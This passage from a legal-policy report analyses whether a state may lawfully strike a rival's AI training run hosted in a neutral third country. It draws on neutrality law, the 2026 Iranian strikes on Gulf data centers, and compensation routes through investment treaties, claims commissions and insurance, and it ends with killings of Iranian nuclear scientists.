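AI companies go abroad for electricity, money and customers. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes several large deals that American and Gulf partners announced in May 2025. Washington was to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, and companies agreed on more than $80 billion of AI investment between the United States and Saudi Arabia. In November 2025, Microsoft said its investment in the UAE would total $15.2 billion by the end of 2029. Egan recommends keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies and offering other partners less powerful computing. If Washington followed that advice, the Gulf sites would hold less of what a rival might want to destroy.

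Chinese companies also go abroad for chips that they can't buy at home. In 2025 American export controls restricted sales of the best chips to China, but generally did not stop Chinese companies from renting them elsewhere. The Wall Street Journal reported in June 2025 that four Chinese engineers had each flown with 15 hard drives of training data to Malaysia, where their employer had rented about 300 servers. In November the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in Southeast Asian data centers. If the United States ever wanted to stop a Chinese training run by bombing the data center, the target might therefore be in Malaysia, which is on decent terms with both governments and also has Microsoft and Google data centers.

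### In peacetime

The law of neutrality applies only when other states are already at war. No states are at war in the test case, so B can't rely on it, but it doesn't need to because Article 2(4) of the UN Charter protects it directly. A's strike on B, which has threatened nobody, breaches that article.

Proof that C was about to attack would give A a right of self-defense against C, but A would still have to justify using force on B's territory. Many lawyers would accept the justification that C was launching its attack from there, but a training run is not the launch of an attack.

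A third-country host also makes it harder for A to show that it had no choice. B isn't A's rival, and it controls the campus's permits and power supply, so A could offer B money or a trade deal to suspend the run, or threaten sanctions if B refused. Israel had none of these options in 1981, because Saddam Hussein would not have closed his own reactor for a trade deal.

### Neutral territory in wartime

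Now suppose A and C are already at war over something else, and B stays out. The main treaty is the *Hague Convention (V) Respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907). Article 1 makes neutral territory "inviolable". In return, the neutral must keep the warring states from using its territory for certain purposes, including moving troops, munitions or supplies across it, recruiting fighters, and setting up radio stations to communicate with their forces. Under Article 10, a neutral that uses force to resist such violations does not commit a hostile act.

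The convention applies only if all the warring states have joined it. Kudrin (2026) notes in *The U.S.-Iran War* that the Gulf states hosting American bases never joined, though many scholars think its rules bind everyone as customary law. She also quotes the British military manual, which says that the UN Charter has "to a large extent, superseded" traditional neutrality law. On that view, the Charter is still B's best protection in wartime.

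Many governments also take a position between neutrality and war, which Redaelli and Bultrini (2026) call non-belligerency in *Gulf States and Iran*. Their example is Germany in 2003, which let thousands of American troops pass through its bases on their way to Iraq. A non-belligerent country has given up impartiality but has not joined the war, so the enemy of the country it helps gets no general right to attack it.

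For data centers, this adds a condition to the rules on military objectives. Even if C's forces use the campus so heavily that it would be a lawful target in C's own territory, A can't bomb it in a neutral country on that ground alone. According to Just Security, Israeli military intelligence reportedly stored intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands and ran an OpenAI language model there. If military use were enough, Iran could lawfully have fired missiles at a Dutch data center during its war with Israel in June 2025. UNIDIR warns that armies that spread their computing across neutral countries may draw attacks far from the fighting.

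### Is a cloud more like a cable or a supply base?

A will say that B broke its duties by letting C's army use the campus. B's best answer is Article 8 of the Hague Convention, which does not require a neutral state to stop warring states from using telegraph or telephone cables and radio equipment in its territory, even if private companies own them.

There is a good case for extending this rule to cloud computing. Like a telegraph company, a cloud company sells a service to the public and can't easily tell which customers are helping to fight a war. Austria similarly argues that a neutral country would have to monitor its networks excessively to know everything that passes through them. Its official position appears with those of other governments in *Neutrality*, from the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defense center in Estonia. Article 7 also supports B's case, because it lets private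 firms in a neutral country export weapons to either side. It would seem odd if a company in B could sell artillery shells to C's army but not rent it a server.

The case against is that a data center does more than a cable, which only delivers the message somebody put into it. A data center can turn satellite pictures into a list of targets, which is work an army would otherwise do at its own headquarters, and a neutral may not host a headquarters. The exception for exports doesn't really cover rented servers either, since shells leave the country before anyone fires them, while the servers stay in B as they work for C's army.

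Several governments distinguish communication from other military uses of a neutral state's infrastructure. France says that a neutral must prevent warring states from using computer infrastructure on its territory, but need not stop them from using its networks to communicate. Costa Rica takes much the same view. The Czech Republic says that a neutral may not let a warring state use infrastructure on its territory for military purposes, except for public, openly accessible networks such as the internet. A rented server is not open to the public in that sense, so this exception would not cover it.

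The *Tallinn Manual*, a guide to the law on cyber operations written by experts the CCDCOE convened, protects public and private infrastructure in neutral territory, including civilian infrastructure that belongs to one of the warring states. By that standard, C's ownership would not make the campus a lawful target. But if the neutral state fails to stop one side from using its systems to fight, the manual lets the other side take measures against that use. The CCDCOE adds that any use of force must still comply with the UN Charter. The manual's rules mainly cover hacking, so they offer little guidance on training an AI model.

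Shipbuilding may be a closer precedent for training. During the American Civil War, a shipyard near Liverpool built the *Alabama*, which captured or destroyed dozens of Union merchant ships. In 1872 arbitrators ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for failing to stop the *Alabama* and other Confederate raiders. Another of the 1907 conventions requires neutrals to try to prevent anyone from fitting out a ship in their ports for use against a country with which they are at peace. Training a model to guide C's missiles looks more like fitting out a warship than sending a telegram. But this rule covers ships, and the drafters deliberately did not restrict the ordinary arms trade, so B could reply that a model is just another export.

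No court has decided any of this. The table gives what seem the most plausible answers.

| What happens on B's campus while A and C are at war | Closest rule from 1907 | What B probably has to do |
|---|---|---|
| C's army sends messages through the campus's network | Article 8 on cables | Nothing, if it treats A the same way |
| C's army stores intelligence there | Disputed | Perhaps stop it, once it knows |
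| C's army picks targets in A with software on rented servers | Articles 3 and 5 on military installations | Stop it, once it knows |
| C's army trains a model to guide missiles | The ban on fitting out warships | Perhaps stop it |
| C's company trains a general model for sale | None | Nothing |

The last row describes the run that A wants to stop. Even in wartime, B could allow the run without breaching its neutrality, unless C's armed forces took it over.

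The comparison with cables also creates a problem for B, because under Article 9 a neutral that restricts access must restrict both sides equally and make private owners do the same. Italy and the Netherlands apply this rule to computer systems. C's company would surely refuse to rent chips to A's army, and C's export controls would probably forbid it. B might then have to shut out both armies. The company would lose its military tenant, but the campus would stay within the rules.

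Most of these positions are recent. In *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace*, Cordey and Kohler (2021) found only six states that had said how neutrality law applied to computer networks, and no publicly known practice. China and Russia were then contesting whether humanitarian law, which Cordey and Kohler take to include neutrality law, applied to cyberspace. That dispute matters more for hacking than for a missile strike, because a missile physically crosses the border.

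### If the host is "unwilling or unable"

Some governments hold that a state may use force on another's territory if the government there is "unwilling or unable" to stop a threat. The idea has roots in neutrality law. When American troops entered Cambodia in 1970 to attack North Vietnamese bases, the US government argued that Cambodia couldn't keep North Vietnam out. A more recent manual on air and missile warfare, which Kudrin quotes, still allows force to end a serious violation of neutrality without a "feasible and timely alternative".

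The modern doctrine mostly concerns armed groups. The United States, Australia, Canada and Turkey relied on it, in slightly different words, to justify bombing the Islamic State in Syria. Mexico and Brazil have rejected it, and China told a UN meeting in 2021 that force against such groups on another state's territory requires that state's consent. The two leading AI powers therefore disagree about the doctrine, and either could find its own position inconvenient. China might want to strike an American data center campus in the Gulf despite its insistence on consent, and the United States might then have to explain why its reasoning in Syria didn't cover that strike.

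The "unwilling or unable" doctrine gives A little support, even as its supporters state it. They use it to explain why a state that has been attacked may respond on another state's soil, but it doesn't establish that an attack has occurred. B is plainly able to stop the run, since it can cut the power. Whether B is unwilling depends on whether A has asked, and A may not want to ask because a warning would give C's company time to copy the model elsewhere. If A asks and B refuses, B has only declined to close a lawful business. If the doctrine treated that refusal as grounds for bombing, any state could dictate what its neighbors may host.

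### If the host lends its territory

A's other option is to argue that B has joined in the rival's aggression. Under Article 3(f) of the UN's 1974 Definition of Aggression, a state commits aggression if it places its territory "at the disposal of another State" and lets that state use it to commit aggression against a third. Belarus fitted this description in 2022, when Russia invaded Ukraine partly from Belarusian territory.

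According to Redaelli and Bultrini, Article 3(f) requires that the other state actually use the territory for an attack, so a military base or a defense agreement is not enough by itself. Even then, they point out, lending the territory isn't automatically an armed attack by the host. If the bases are indispensable to an ongoing attack, the victim may hit them, but it may treat the host as a full opponent only if the host's own forces take part, for example by helping to choose targets. If the host merely supports the war in other ways, the victim may demand compensation or suspend agreements with it, but may not use force.

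B's campus fails this test early because B gave a company land to build on and never put territory at C's disposal, and C is not attacking A. A's argument would be stronger if C had started a war and its forces were using the 50 megawatts of computing capacity they rent to run their bombing campaign. A would still have to show that B knew about this and that destroying those servers would actually hinder the bombing. Even then, the argument would not justify striking the rest of the campus.

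### Iran's case against its neighbors

Iran made both arguments in 2026. At the Security Council on 28 February, it said that it would respond only against American bases and assets "that operate beyond the control of the host States", according to the United Nations record. That is close to a claim that the hosts were unable to stop the attacks. By 9 March, Iran was blaming the hosts. In letters about Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain, its ambassador cited Article 3(f) and the duty not to let one's territory be used to harm others, as reported in Eghtesad Online's *Strikes on US Bases Deemed Legitimate Self-Defense* (2026). He also claimed that strikes on American interests did not infringe the hosts' sovereignty. Iran's positions are hard to reconcile, because a government can hardly be responsible for allowing attacks from a base it doesn't control.

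Eghtesad Online's *UN Envoy Condemns Use of Kuwaiti, Qatari, Saudi Soil by US* (2026) prints three later letters, from 26 March, which list the dates and times of American flights that Iran said had used Kuwaiti, Qatari and Saudi airspace. The lists have twelve entries for Qatar, more than thirty for Saudi Arabia and one, a drone, for Kuwait. The National (2026) reports similar accusations against the UAE. If the lists are accurate, they help to justify strikes on the airfields those planes used. None of the entries in the three letters concerns a data center, and all the flights took place at least two weeks after the first strikes on Amazon. Redaelli and Bultrini think that strikes on infrastructure other than the bases need a separate and "much more demanding" justification, and Iran's letters contain none for the strikes on Amazon.

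The Gulf states replied that they had promised to keep out of the war. In January, the UAE had said it would not let its territory, waters or airspace be used for attacks on Iran, according to The National's *Iran demands reparations from Gulf states* (2026). The six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council cited such assurances in a joint letter and called Iran's use of Article 51 arbitrary, GDN Online reports. In July, Qatar held Iran fully responsible and reserved its own right to respond under Article 51, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Qatar addresses two identical letters to the United Nations* (2026).

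A promise doesn't prove that American planes stayed away, and outsiders can't check most of Iran's list. *Targeting neutral states*, an opinion article in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, argues that the Gulf states lost their neutrality merely by hosting American forces, even if they knew nothing about the operations. But a state can lose its neutrality without becoming a target, as Germany's position in 2003 illustrates. According to Opinio Juris' *Attacking Foreign Bases in Self-Defence* (2026), Marko Milanovic thinks the bases were largely not used to attack Iran and that Iran's strikes on them were neither necessary nor proportionate. The Security Council sided with the Gulf states in Resolution 2817, which Iran called "manifestly unjust", Rudaw reports.

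B would be in a better position than any of these governments. The UAE had to persuade others that it was keeping its distance from a war while hosting a major American air base. B would not have to do this, because it has only a data center and there is no war.

### Who would speak up for B?

If A strikes its rival C's computing capacity in a third country, B, more governments have a reason to object than if A had struck C's own territory. C could condemn a strike on its own soil too, but some governments would see a quarrel between two great powers. B can say that it was bombed over a quarrel between other countries. Its allies have to worry about their promises to B, and every other country that hosts foreign data centers has to wonder whether it is next. The thirty customers' states chose B partly because it looked safe, and some of them may be A's friends. A may also have destroyed chips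 that its own companies were renting.

The strike might also help C militarily. Austria holds that a neutral state's duties lapse once it suffers an armed attack. On that view, if A and C were at war, A's strike would free B to open its airfields to C.

In October 1985 Israeli jets struck in a third country, destroying the headquarters of the Palestine Liberation Organization near Tunis. Israel argued that Tunisia was responsible for what it harbored. The Security Council condemned the raid by 14 votes to none, with the United States abstaining, but imposed no sanctions.

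In September 2025 Israel bombed Hamas officials in Doha, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu warned countries that host such people to expel them or bring them to justice, "because if you don't, we will". All fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States, agreed on a statement condemning the strike, though it did not name Israel. Within three weeks Netanyahu apologized to Qatar's prime minister in a call from the White House.

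Tunisia had at least as good a legal case as Qatar, so law doesn't explain the difference. Washington could put pressure on Israel, and it needed Qatar, which hosts the largest American base in the Middle East, sells gas to much of the world and was mediating in the Gaza war. Tunisia was a friendly country, but the United States could disappoint it without much harm to its own interests.

If B is small, it will probably get a condemnation of the strike, unless A or a state friendly to A can veto it. Any further support depends on which states need B. The campus gives C and the thirty customers' states a stake in B, but much of that stake disappears when the building is destroyed. C's company may rebuild at home, behind better air defenses, and the customers will move their data to wherever they can find space. If B depends on A for trade or fears another strike, its own government might be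 the first to call for calm.

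## Who can claim compensation for a destroyed data center

After A's strike, the owner of the campus, D's fund, the banks, the customers and B itself would all want compensation. Foreign investors would mostly end up suing B, because investment treaties make the bombed state easier to sue than the attacker. In these treaties, each state promises to protect the other's investors and lets them take it to arbitration. About 2,660 investment agreements are in force, according to Leeds Beckett University's *Investor Compensation for Amazon Data Centre Strikes in the Iran War* (2026). Each state's promise normally covers only investments on its own territory. The campus is in B, so its owner could use a treaty between B and C to sue B. A treaty between A and C would cover only what C's companies had built in A.

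### What a host owes its investors

Most investment treaties promise "full protection and security". *AAPL v. Sri Lanka* (1990), the first award under such a treaty, held that a host state owes investors due diligence, meaning reasonable care, and does not insure them against every loss. AAPL, a Hong Kong company, owned 48 percent of a shrimp farm in eastern Sri Lanka. In January 1987 the army attacked Tamil rebels in the area, and the fighting destroyed the farm. AAPL argued that Sri Lanka had to pay regardless of fault, but the arbitrators disagreed.

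The treaty also had a war-loss clause, as many do. Such clauses usually require a host that compensates anyone for war damage to treat foreign investors no worse than its own citizens or investors from other countries. They also usually require the host to pay for property that its own forces seize or needlessly destroy. AAPL couldn't rely on this second requirement because it couldn't prove that soldiers rather than rebels had destroyed the farm. It still won, by two votes to one, because the army could have tried to get suspected rebels off the farm peacefully before attacking. So an investor doesn't always have to prove who destroyed its property if it can show that the host neglected a sensible precaution.

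AAPL gained little from winning. It had claimed $8 million, according to UNCTAD's *AAPL v. Sri Lanka*, and received $460,000 for its share of the farm's physical assets. The dissenting arbitrator would have allowed at most $300,000, the amount AAPL had invested, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *20 Years of Investment Treaty Jurisprudence* (2010).

In *AMT v. Zaire* (1997) the host state had done much less. Soldiers looted an American company's battery factory in Kinshasa in 1991 and again in 1993. The tribunal found that Zaire had done nothing to protect the factory, and thought it hardly mattered whether the looters were soldiers or ordinary thieves. It awarded the company $9 million. Tribunals may be more lenient with a poor state that tries and fails. Looters ransacked a Greek road builder's site in Albania during the unrest of 1997. In 2009 an arbitrator rejected the builder's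 claim against Albania, partly because the Albanian police had so few resources.

None of these cases involved a foreign state's missiles. Reasonable care would probably not require B to buy a missile defense system for one company. B also has cities and airports to protect, and arbitrators would hesitate to tell a government where to put its interceptors. Even expensive defenses fail, as Saudi Arabia's did at Abqaiq. The owner would have a stronger claim over cheaper measures, for example if B had learned of A's plan and not warned the company in time to evacuate its staff. B could also be liable if it had attracted the campus by promising air defense in a contract. Since the Gulf strikes, investors can argue that any host should expect attacks on data centers, but B can reply that the investors should have expected them too. If A attacked without warning in peacetime, the owner's claim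 against B would probably fail.

The war-loss clause would not help the owner much either, because B's forces did not destroy anything. Leeds Beckett University applies this reasoning to Amazon. Under the 1999 investment treaty between the United States and Bahrain, Bahrain does not automatically owe Amazon compensation for damage Iran caused, but if it compensates local companies, it must treat Amazon equally. The UAE, where two of the three damaged sites stand, has no investment treaty with the United States, only a 2004 framework agreement that gives investors no such rights. Companies sometimes avoid this problem by investing through a subsidiary in a country with a suitable treaty, but they must do so before a dispute is foreseeable.

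### Why investors won against Russia over Crimea

Ukrainian investors have nevertheless won compensation from the state that attacked their country. After Russia took Crimea in 2014, they argued that their property there now stood on Russian territory for the purposes of a 1998 treaty between Russia and Ukraine, and that Russia had expropriated it. *Jurisdiction Ratione Loci*, a study of the resulting cases, counts eleven known arbitrations as of July 2025 and finds that the tribunals overwhelmingly sided with the investors. In 2023, a tribunal ordered Russia to pay the Ukrainian gas company Naftogaz and its affiliates about $5 billion, the largest known award. Russia has refused to pay, so Naftogaz has been trying to seize Russian state property in other countries.

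The tribunals didn't have to decide who rightfully owned Crimea. Ackermann and Wuschka explain that investment treaties generally remain in force during a war and can cover foreign territory that a state effectively controls. They suggest using the test from the law of occupation, which is whether the state exercises actual authority there. Russia did in Crimea, where it ran the courts and the police, so it could have protected the investors' property, as the treaty required, instead of taking it.

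A missile strike gives A no such authority over the campus. A can't police the site or protect property there, before or after the strike. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The ECHR Findings in the Case Ukraine and the Netherlands v Russia* (2023) contrasts Crimea with western Ukraine, which Russia has mainly hit with missiles and where the Flex electronics factory in Mukachevo is located. Ackermann and Wuschka see difficulties even in areas that Russian troops have entered, because control there keeps changing.

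The owner might find a counterargument in human rights law. After NATO bombed Serbia's state television building in 1999, relatives of the dead sued the alliance's European members, but the European Court of Human Rights held in 2001 that bombing people from the air did not bring them under the attackers' jurisdiction. In July 2025 the same court held Russia responsible for its bombardment of Ukraine, stressing that Russia had planned a long campaign to gain control over the country. The owner could ask an investment tribunal to reason as the court did in 2025. But A wants to destroy one site, not control B, and investment treaties usually refer to a state's "territory", which is harder to interpret broadly than "jurisdiction".

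Oddly, the owner might have a good claim against A under a treaty between A and C if A's troops occupied the campus for a year and carried off the chips, but A probably owes the owner nothing under that treaty if it destroys everything from a distance.

### Claims between governments

B has the best claim and doesn't need an investment treaty to make it. A state that breaks international law must make full reparation. The Permanent Court of International Justice gave the classic statement of this rule in 1928, in a case about a German-owned nitrate factory at Chorzów that Poland had taken over. It held that reparation must, as far as possible, "wipe out all the consequences of the illegal act". For B, reparation would include compensation for deaths and injuries, damaged public property and the cost of the emergency.

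Getting a ruling would be harder. The International Court of Justice can hear the case only if A has accepted its jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor China currently accepts it in general. Uganda had accepted it, and in 2022 the Court ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for its invasion, far less than the $11 billion-plus Congo had requested. In 1986 the Court also ruled that the United States owed Nicaragua reparation, but the United States refused to pay, and a new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim in 1991.

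A Security Council finding that a state is entitled to compensation may not lead to payment. In June 1981, the Council declared Iraq entitled to redress for Israel's destruction of the Osirak reactor, and in November the General Assembly demanded that Israel pay. Israel agreed only to compensate the family of the French engineer who died in the strike.

C can seek compensation for the owner through diplomatic protection, in which a state takes up a claim for harm that another state unlawfully caused its citizen or company. C would have to identify a rule that A broke in its treatment of the company, since the ban on force mainly protects B. The most obvious choice is the rules of humanitarian law on civilian objects. Normally the company must first sue in A's courts. The International Law Commission's 2006 draft on diplomatic protection makes an exception if the company had no relevant connection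 with A, and the owner never chose to deal with A.

The claim then belongs to C's government, which could pursue it, drop it or trade it for a concession on something else. Under *Barcelona Traction*, D normally has no such claim, so D's fund would depend on C recovering something and the company then sharing it.

It is uncertain whether the customers' states can claim compensation for themselves. Under the Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility, any state may object to a breach of a duty owed to the whole world, such as the ban on aggression, and demand that the attacker stop and compensate the victim. To claim compensation for itself, a state must show that the breach specially affected it. A customer's state could argue this if the strike permanently destroyed its land register or hospital records. No court has decided whether such a loss would be enough, and a few days without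 a tax website almost certainly wouldn't be.

### Suing the attacker

Salah Idris, who owned Al-Shifa, sued the United States in its own courts for $50 million, arguing that the government had taken his property without compensation. In 2004 an appeals court rejected the claim because the president had treated the factory as an enemy military target. In a separate suit, Idris asked a court to declare that the United States should have compensated him and to order it to withdraw its statements linking him to bin Laden. Another appeals court dismissed that case in 2010, holding that judges may not decide whether the president was right to order a strike. Several judges thought this reasoning too broad but agreed that Idris should lose. No court ever examined the facts of his case, though they were unusually favorable to him.

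The campus owner would also have trouble suing A in C's courts. States are generally immune from foreign lawsuits over what their armed forces do, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice upheld Germany's immunity even for Nazi war crimes. But since 2022, Ukrainian courts have refused to grant Russia immunity for its invasion, and *War compensations for Ukrainians* (Naiduk, 2026) reports that some victims are bringing civil actions. A court in C could also refuse A immunity, but its judgment would be useful only where A had property that the owner could seize.

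A would also argue that war damage doesn't have to be paid for. In 1898, during the Spanish-American War, the US Navy cut telegraph cables belonging to a British firm, the Cuba Submarine Telegraph Company, to disrupt Spanish military messages. Abuwasel writes that an arbitration tribunal refused the company compensation in 1923, ruling that cutting the cables was a legitimate act of war. The tribunal also noted that the company's concessions from Spain obliged it to carry official messages. Abuwasel concludes that private claims for the 2026 data center strikes are very unlikely to succeed.

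That may be true of strikes on military servers in the middle of a war, but the award helps A less in the test case. International law did not forbid states to go to war when the Navy cut the cables, but it does now, and an aggressor can owe compensation even for attacks that comply with humanitarian law. The extent of this liability is disputed. A claims commission found that Eritrea had illegally started its 1998 war with Ethiopia, but in 2009 it declined to make Eritrea pay for everything that followed. In the test case there was no war before A's missiles arrived, so it would be hard to separate the damage from the illegal decision to attack.

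### Commissions that paid

Large payments for war damage have usually come from special bodies, and the biggest was the UN Compensation Commission for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. After Iraq's defeat, the Security Council declared it liable for direct losses to foreign governments, citizens and companies, and Iraq accepted this, so nobody had to prove in court that the invasion was illegal. The commission received about 2.7 million claims for $352 billion and awarded $52.4 billion, or 15 percent of the amount claimed (Gaffey 2022, *Letter dated 10 February 2022 from the President of the Governing Council*).

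Governments filed nearly all the claims for their companies and citizens. The money came from Iraq's oil exports, with the commission taking 30 percent of the proceeds at first and 5 percent from 2003. It paid individuals with small claims first and never paid interest. Iraq made the last payment in January 2022, nearly 31 years after the war. The largest award was $14.7 billion for the Kuwait Petroleum Corporation, whose wells Iraqi troops had set on fire, according to The Daily Tribune's *Iraq pays last chunk of $52.4 billion Gulf War reparations*.

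The commission also compensated people and businesses in Israel, which Iraq had hit with missiles but never invaded. So a company could recover money for missile damage without showing that the attacker controlled the territory. Iraq paid for these awards, though it had received no compensation for Israel's strike on its Osirak reactor.

American companies did fairly well at getting compensation after Iran's revolution because Washington had frozen about $12 billion in Iranian assets. In the 1981 deal that freed the embassy hostages, the two countries set up a claims tribunal in The Hague, and Iran put $1 billion of the released money into an account to pay awards. American claimants eventually received more than $2 billion.

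Ukraine is trying to set up a similar system while Russia is still fighting. Its register of damage opened the last of 43 claim categories in September 2026 and had received 195,000 claims by then. Eleven of the categories are for companies and other legal entities (Interfax-Ukraine's *Intl Register of Damage for Ukraine opens all 43 claim categories*). A separate commission is to decide the claims, but it needs 25 ratifications before it can start. In late November Ukraine's foreign minister said the commission was still 13 short (Fakti.bg's *Ukraine calls for swift ratifications of tribunal against Russia*). Nobody had received compensation by September, Naiduk reports.

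Europeans have frozen a great deal of Russian money, and members of the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly have proposed using about €200 billion of it. But other plans for supporting Ukraine compete for the same assets, according to Kyiv Independent's *Europe's compensation register for Russia's victims in Ukraine now fully operational*, and the World Bank puts the cost of reconstruction at $588 billion. Support for the claims commission is also regional. As of August, Canada was the only state outside the Council of Europe that had signed the convention establishing it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine*).

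The owner of the campus would not automatically have access to any of these bodies. The Kuwait commission depended on a defeated aggressor and a Security Council willing to bind it. The Hague tribunal depended on frozen assets, and Ukraine's commission probably will too. If A or a friend of A has a veto on the Council, C and its allies would have to rely on whatever property of A's they could freeze.

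### The bill for one campus

Reuters reported a price of $30 billion for the first gigawatt of Stargate UAE. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave a range of $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, so $30 billion is a cautious figure for the campus in the test case. D's fund provided 40 percent, or $12 billion. Assume that the fund received shares in return, and that the owner put up $9 billion itself and borrowed $9 billion from a bank.

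| Claimant | Loss | Where it could claim | Legal basis | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | $9 billion, lost profits and the half-trained model | Arbitration against B; C could also claim from A | Investment treaty; diplomatic protection | Little or nothing from B; money from A only after a settlement or under pressure |
| D's fund | $12 billion | Arbitration against B | A treaty between B and D, if there is one | Probably nothing, unless B neglected an obvious precaution |
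| Bank | Up to $9 billion | Courts named in the loan contract | The owner's promise to repay | Repayment if the owner can afford it |
| Cloud customer | Fees, data and business | Courts named in the cloud contract | The contract | A refund or credit, rarely the value of lost data |
| B | Deaths, public property, emergency costs and lost taxes | International Court of Justice, if A accepts it, or negotiation | Full reparation for illegal force | The strongest claim, but collecting the money may take decades |

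The losses in the table overlap in law because C could claim for the whole campus on the owner's behalf, but no tribunal should make A pay for the same building twice. B may also have hidden losses. For example, if its utilities had built a power plant specially for the campus, as Abu Dhabi's are doing, the plant would have lost its main customer.

If a commission like Kuwait's awarded 15 percent of a $30 billion claim, the campus's backers would share $4.5 billion. If that money arrived after 15 years without interest, it would be worth about $2.2 billion on the day of the strike, assuming a 5 percent annual return. These figures are illustrative, because the 15 percent is an average over very different claims, some of them inflated. A claim for a well-documented building might recover a larger share, and one for a half-trained model, whose value nobody can check, might recover less.

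The fund from D has an advantage over D's government because even a minority shareholder may be able to sue directly, as AAPL did in its case against Sri Lanka. Treaties often protect shares, and according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, they may also cover loans, leases and contract rights connected with AI data centers. The bank might therefore have a claim too, but only against B. A customer who rents servers by the month would struggle to show that it had invested in B.

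Customers would mainly have to rely on their contracts. A provider will usually plead force majeure, meaning that an event beyond its control kept it from delivering. Abuwasel doubts that this would work in the Gulf and expects cloud companies there to have to refund their customers. In 2017, Dubai's courts ruled against an aviation company that had canceled a charter flight after Saudi Arabia closed its airspace during the war in Yemen. They reasoned that anyone signing a contract during a regional war should expect disruption. The owner of the campus would have a better defense, since B was at peace. Cloud contracts also commonly cap what the provider owes at roughly the fees the customer has paid over the past year, and many are governed by another country's law.

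### Insurance and Amazon's losses

Insurance would probably not cover the loss. Abuwasel notes that standard policies for property and lost business often exclude acts of war, and that special war-risk insurance is complicated and heavily contested. Responsible Statecraft reports that insurance for Gulf data center projects has become much more expensive since the strikes. A war exclusion would be hard to dispute after a missile strike, but a cyberattack leaves more room for argument. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that a war exclusion did not cover a 2017 cyberattack that had cost the drug company Merck about $1.4 billion, although the American government blamed Russia's military for it. Insurers have since rewritten many of their cyber policies.

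The strikes on Amazon show that a company can lose buildings without greatly worrying its investors. Abuwasel gives no estimate of the cost of the damage, but reports that Amazon's shares rose about 3 percent after the attack. Analysts thought customers would now pay Amazon for backups in more regions. A developer whose largest site held its most important training run would be unlikely to see the same response.

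### Do more claimants make for a stronger reaction?

A strike on the campus would leave people with losses in more than thirty countries, but A would not necessarily face a stronger reaction than Israel did in 1981, when nearly all the financial loss was Iraq's. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's strike, yet it did nothing about the attack on Abqaiq, which briefly raised the price of oil for the whole world. Governments and international agencies filed claims with the Kuwait commission through 113 offices, but only after a coalition had defeated Iraq, so the number of claims was a result of the strong reaction and does little to explain it.

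More claimants could even divide A's opponents. The owner and D's fund would have a direct legal route only against B, the state that C and D were supposed to support. B's government might be asking C and D for help at the Security Council while its lawyers contested the investors' claims over a $30 billion campus. C might also prefer a quiet settlement that paid its company, rather than a long campaign on B's behalf.

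Claimants matter more if their governments hold A's money. A state that has frozen A's reserves will find it politically difficult to release them while its own companies and pension funds await compensation. Whether states that A did not injure directly may freeze its assets is legally disputed, but Russia's experience shows that many would anyway. D has the weakest legal claim of any government that lost a large sum. But if A keeps most of its foreign reserves in D's banks, it may have more to fear from D than from the home states of the thirty customers.

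## Killing scientists and engineers

A could try to stop C's company by killing the people who train its models, or it could accidentally kill some of them when its missiles hit the campus. Both have happened in attacks on nuclear programs. Attackers have killed at least sixteen Iranian nuclear scientists since 2010, five in separate ambushes and eleven during the war of June 2025.

### Five ambushes

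RFE/RL's *Assassinations In Iran Attributed To Israel* lists the first four killings, all in Tehran. Bombs killed Masoud Ali-Mohammadi and Majid Shahriari in 2010, and gunmen shot Dariush Rezaeinejad in 2011. In January 2012 a magnetic bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, a supervisor at the Natanz enrichment plant, and his driver. Nobody claimed responsibility, and Iran blamed Israel and the United States.

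After Roshan's death, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton "categorically" denied any American involvement (Council on Foreign Relations, *Iranian Scientists and U.S. Targeted Killings*). Her spokeswoman condemned "any assassination or attack on an innocent person" (Morocco World News, 2012). UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon called such killings unacceptable and added, "Human rights must be protected" (RFE/RL, *UN Chief Says Attacks On Scientists To Be Condemned*). Iran asked the Security Council to condemn the killing, but the Council did not. Iran was then defying the Council's orders to stop enriching uranium, and according to Reuters' *Iran asks U.N. to condemn killing of nuclear scientist* (2012), there was no viable route to a condemnation or a prosecution.

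The fifth victim was Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, widely regarded as the head of Iran's past weapons work. A remote-controlled machine gun killed him on 27 November 2020. In reactions collected by the United States Institute of Peace, the European Union called the killing a "criminal act", Russia a "terrorist act" and China a "violent crime". The UAE and Bahrain condemned it too, ten weeks after signing agreements to normalize relations with Israel. France only noted it "with concern", and the United States did not comment.

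Iran's parliament responded to Fakhrizadeh's killing by voting to suspend UN inspections. Ten days after the killing, Britain, France and Germany issued a joint statement that criticized the vote and Iran's plans for more centrifuges but did not mention Fakhrizadeh. No government seems to have punished Israel.

Sabotage of buildings in the same years drew less comment. When an explosion wrecked a centrifuge workshop at Natanz in July 2020, Iran called it sabotage, but few other governments said anything. The explosion killed nobody, and Iran was slow to name a culprit.

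### June 2025

Israel openly claimed the killings of June 2025. Counts of the dead differ depending on who is included. The Israeli military named eleven senior nuclear scientists. Israel's ambassador to France, Joshua Zarka, said at least fourteen scientists were killed, according to Arab News' *Israel killed at least 14 scientists in an unprecedented attack* (2025). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* lists nineteen names, eleven from the Israeli list and eight from Iranian media. The Institute could not connect those eight with weapons work. One was the wife of a listed scientist, and another was an AI expert who may have died because a neighboring building exploded. Eleven is therefore the safest figure for nuclear scientists whom Israel meant to kill.

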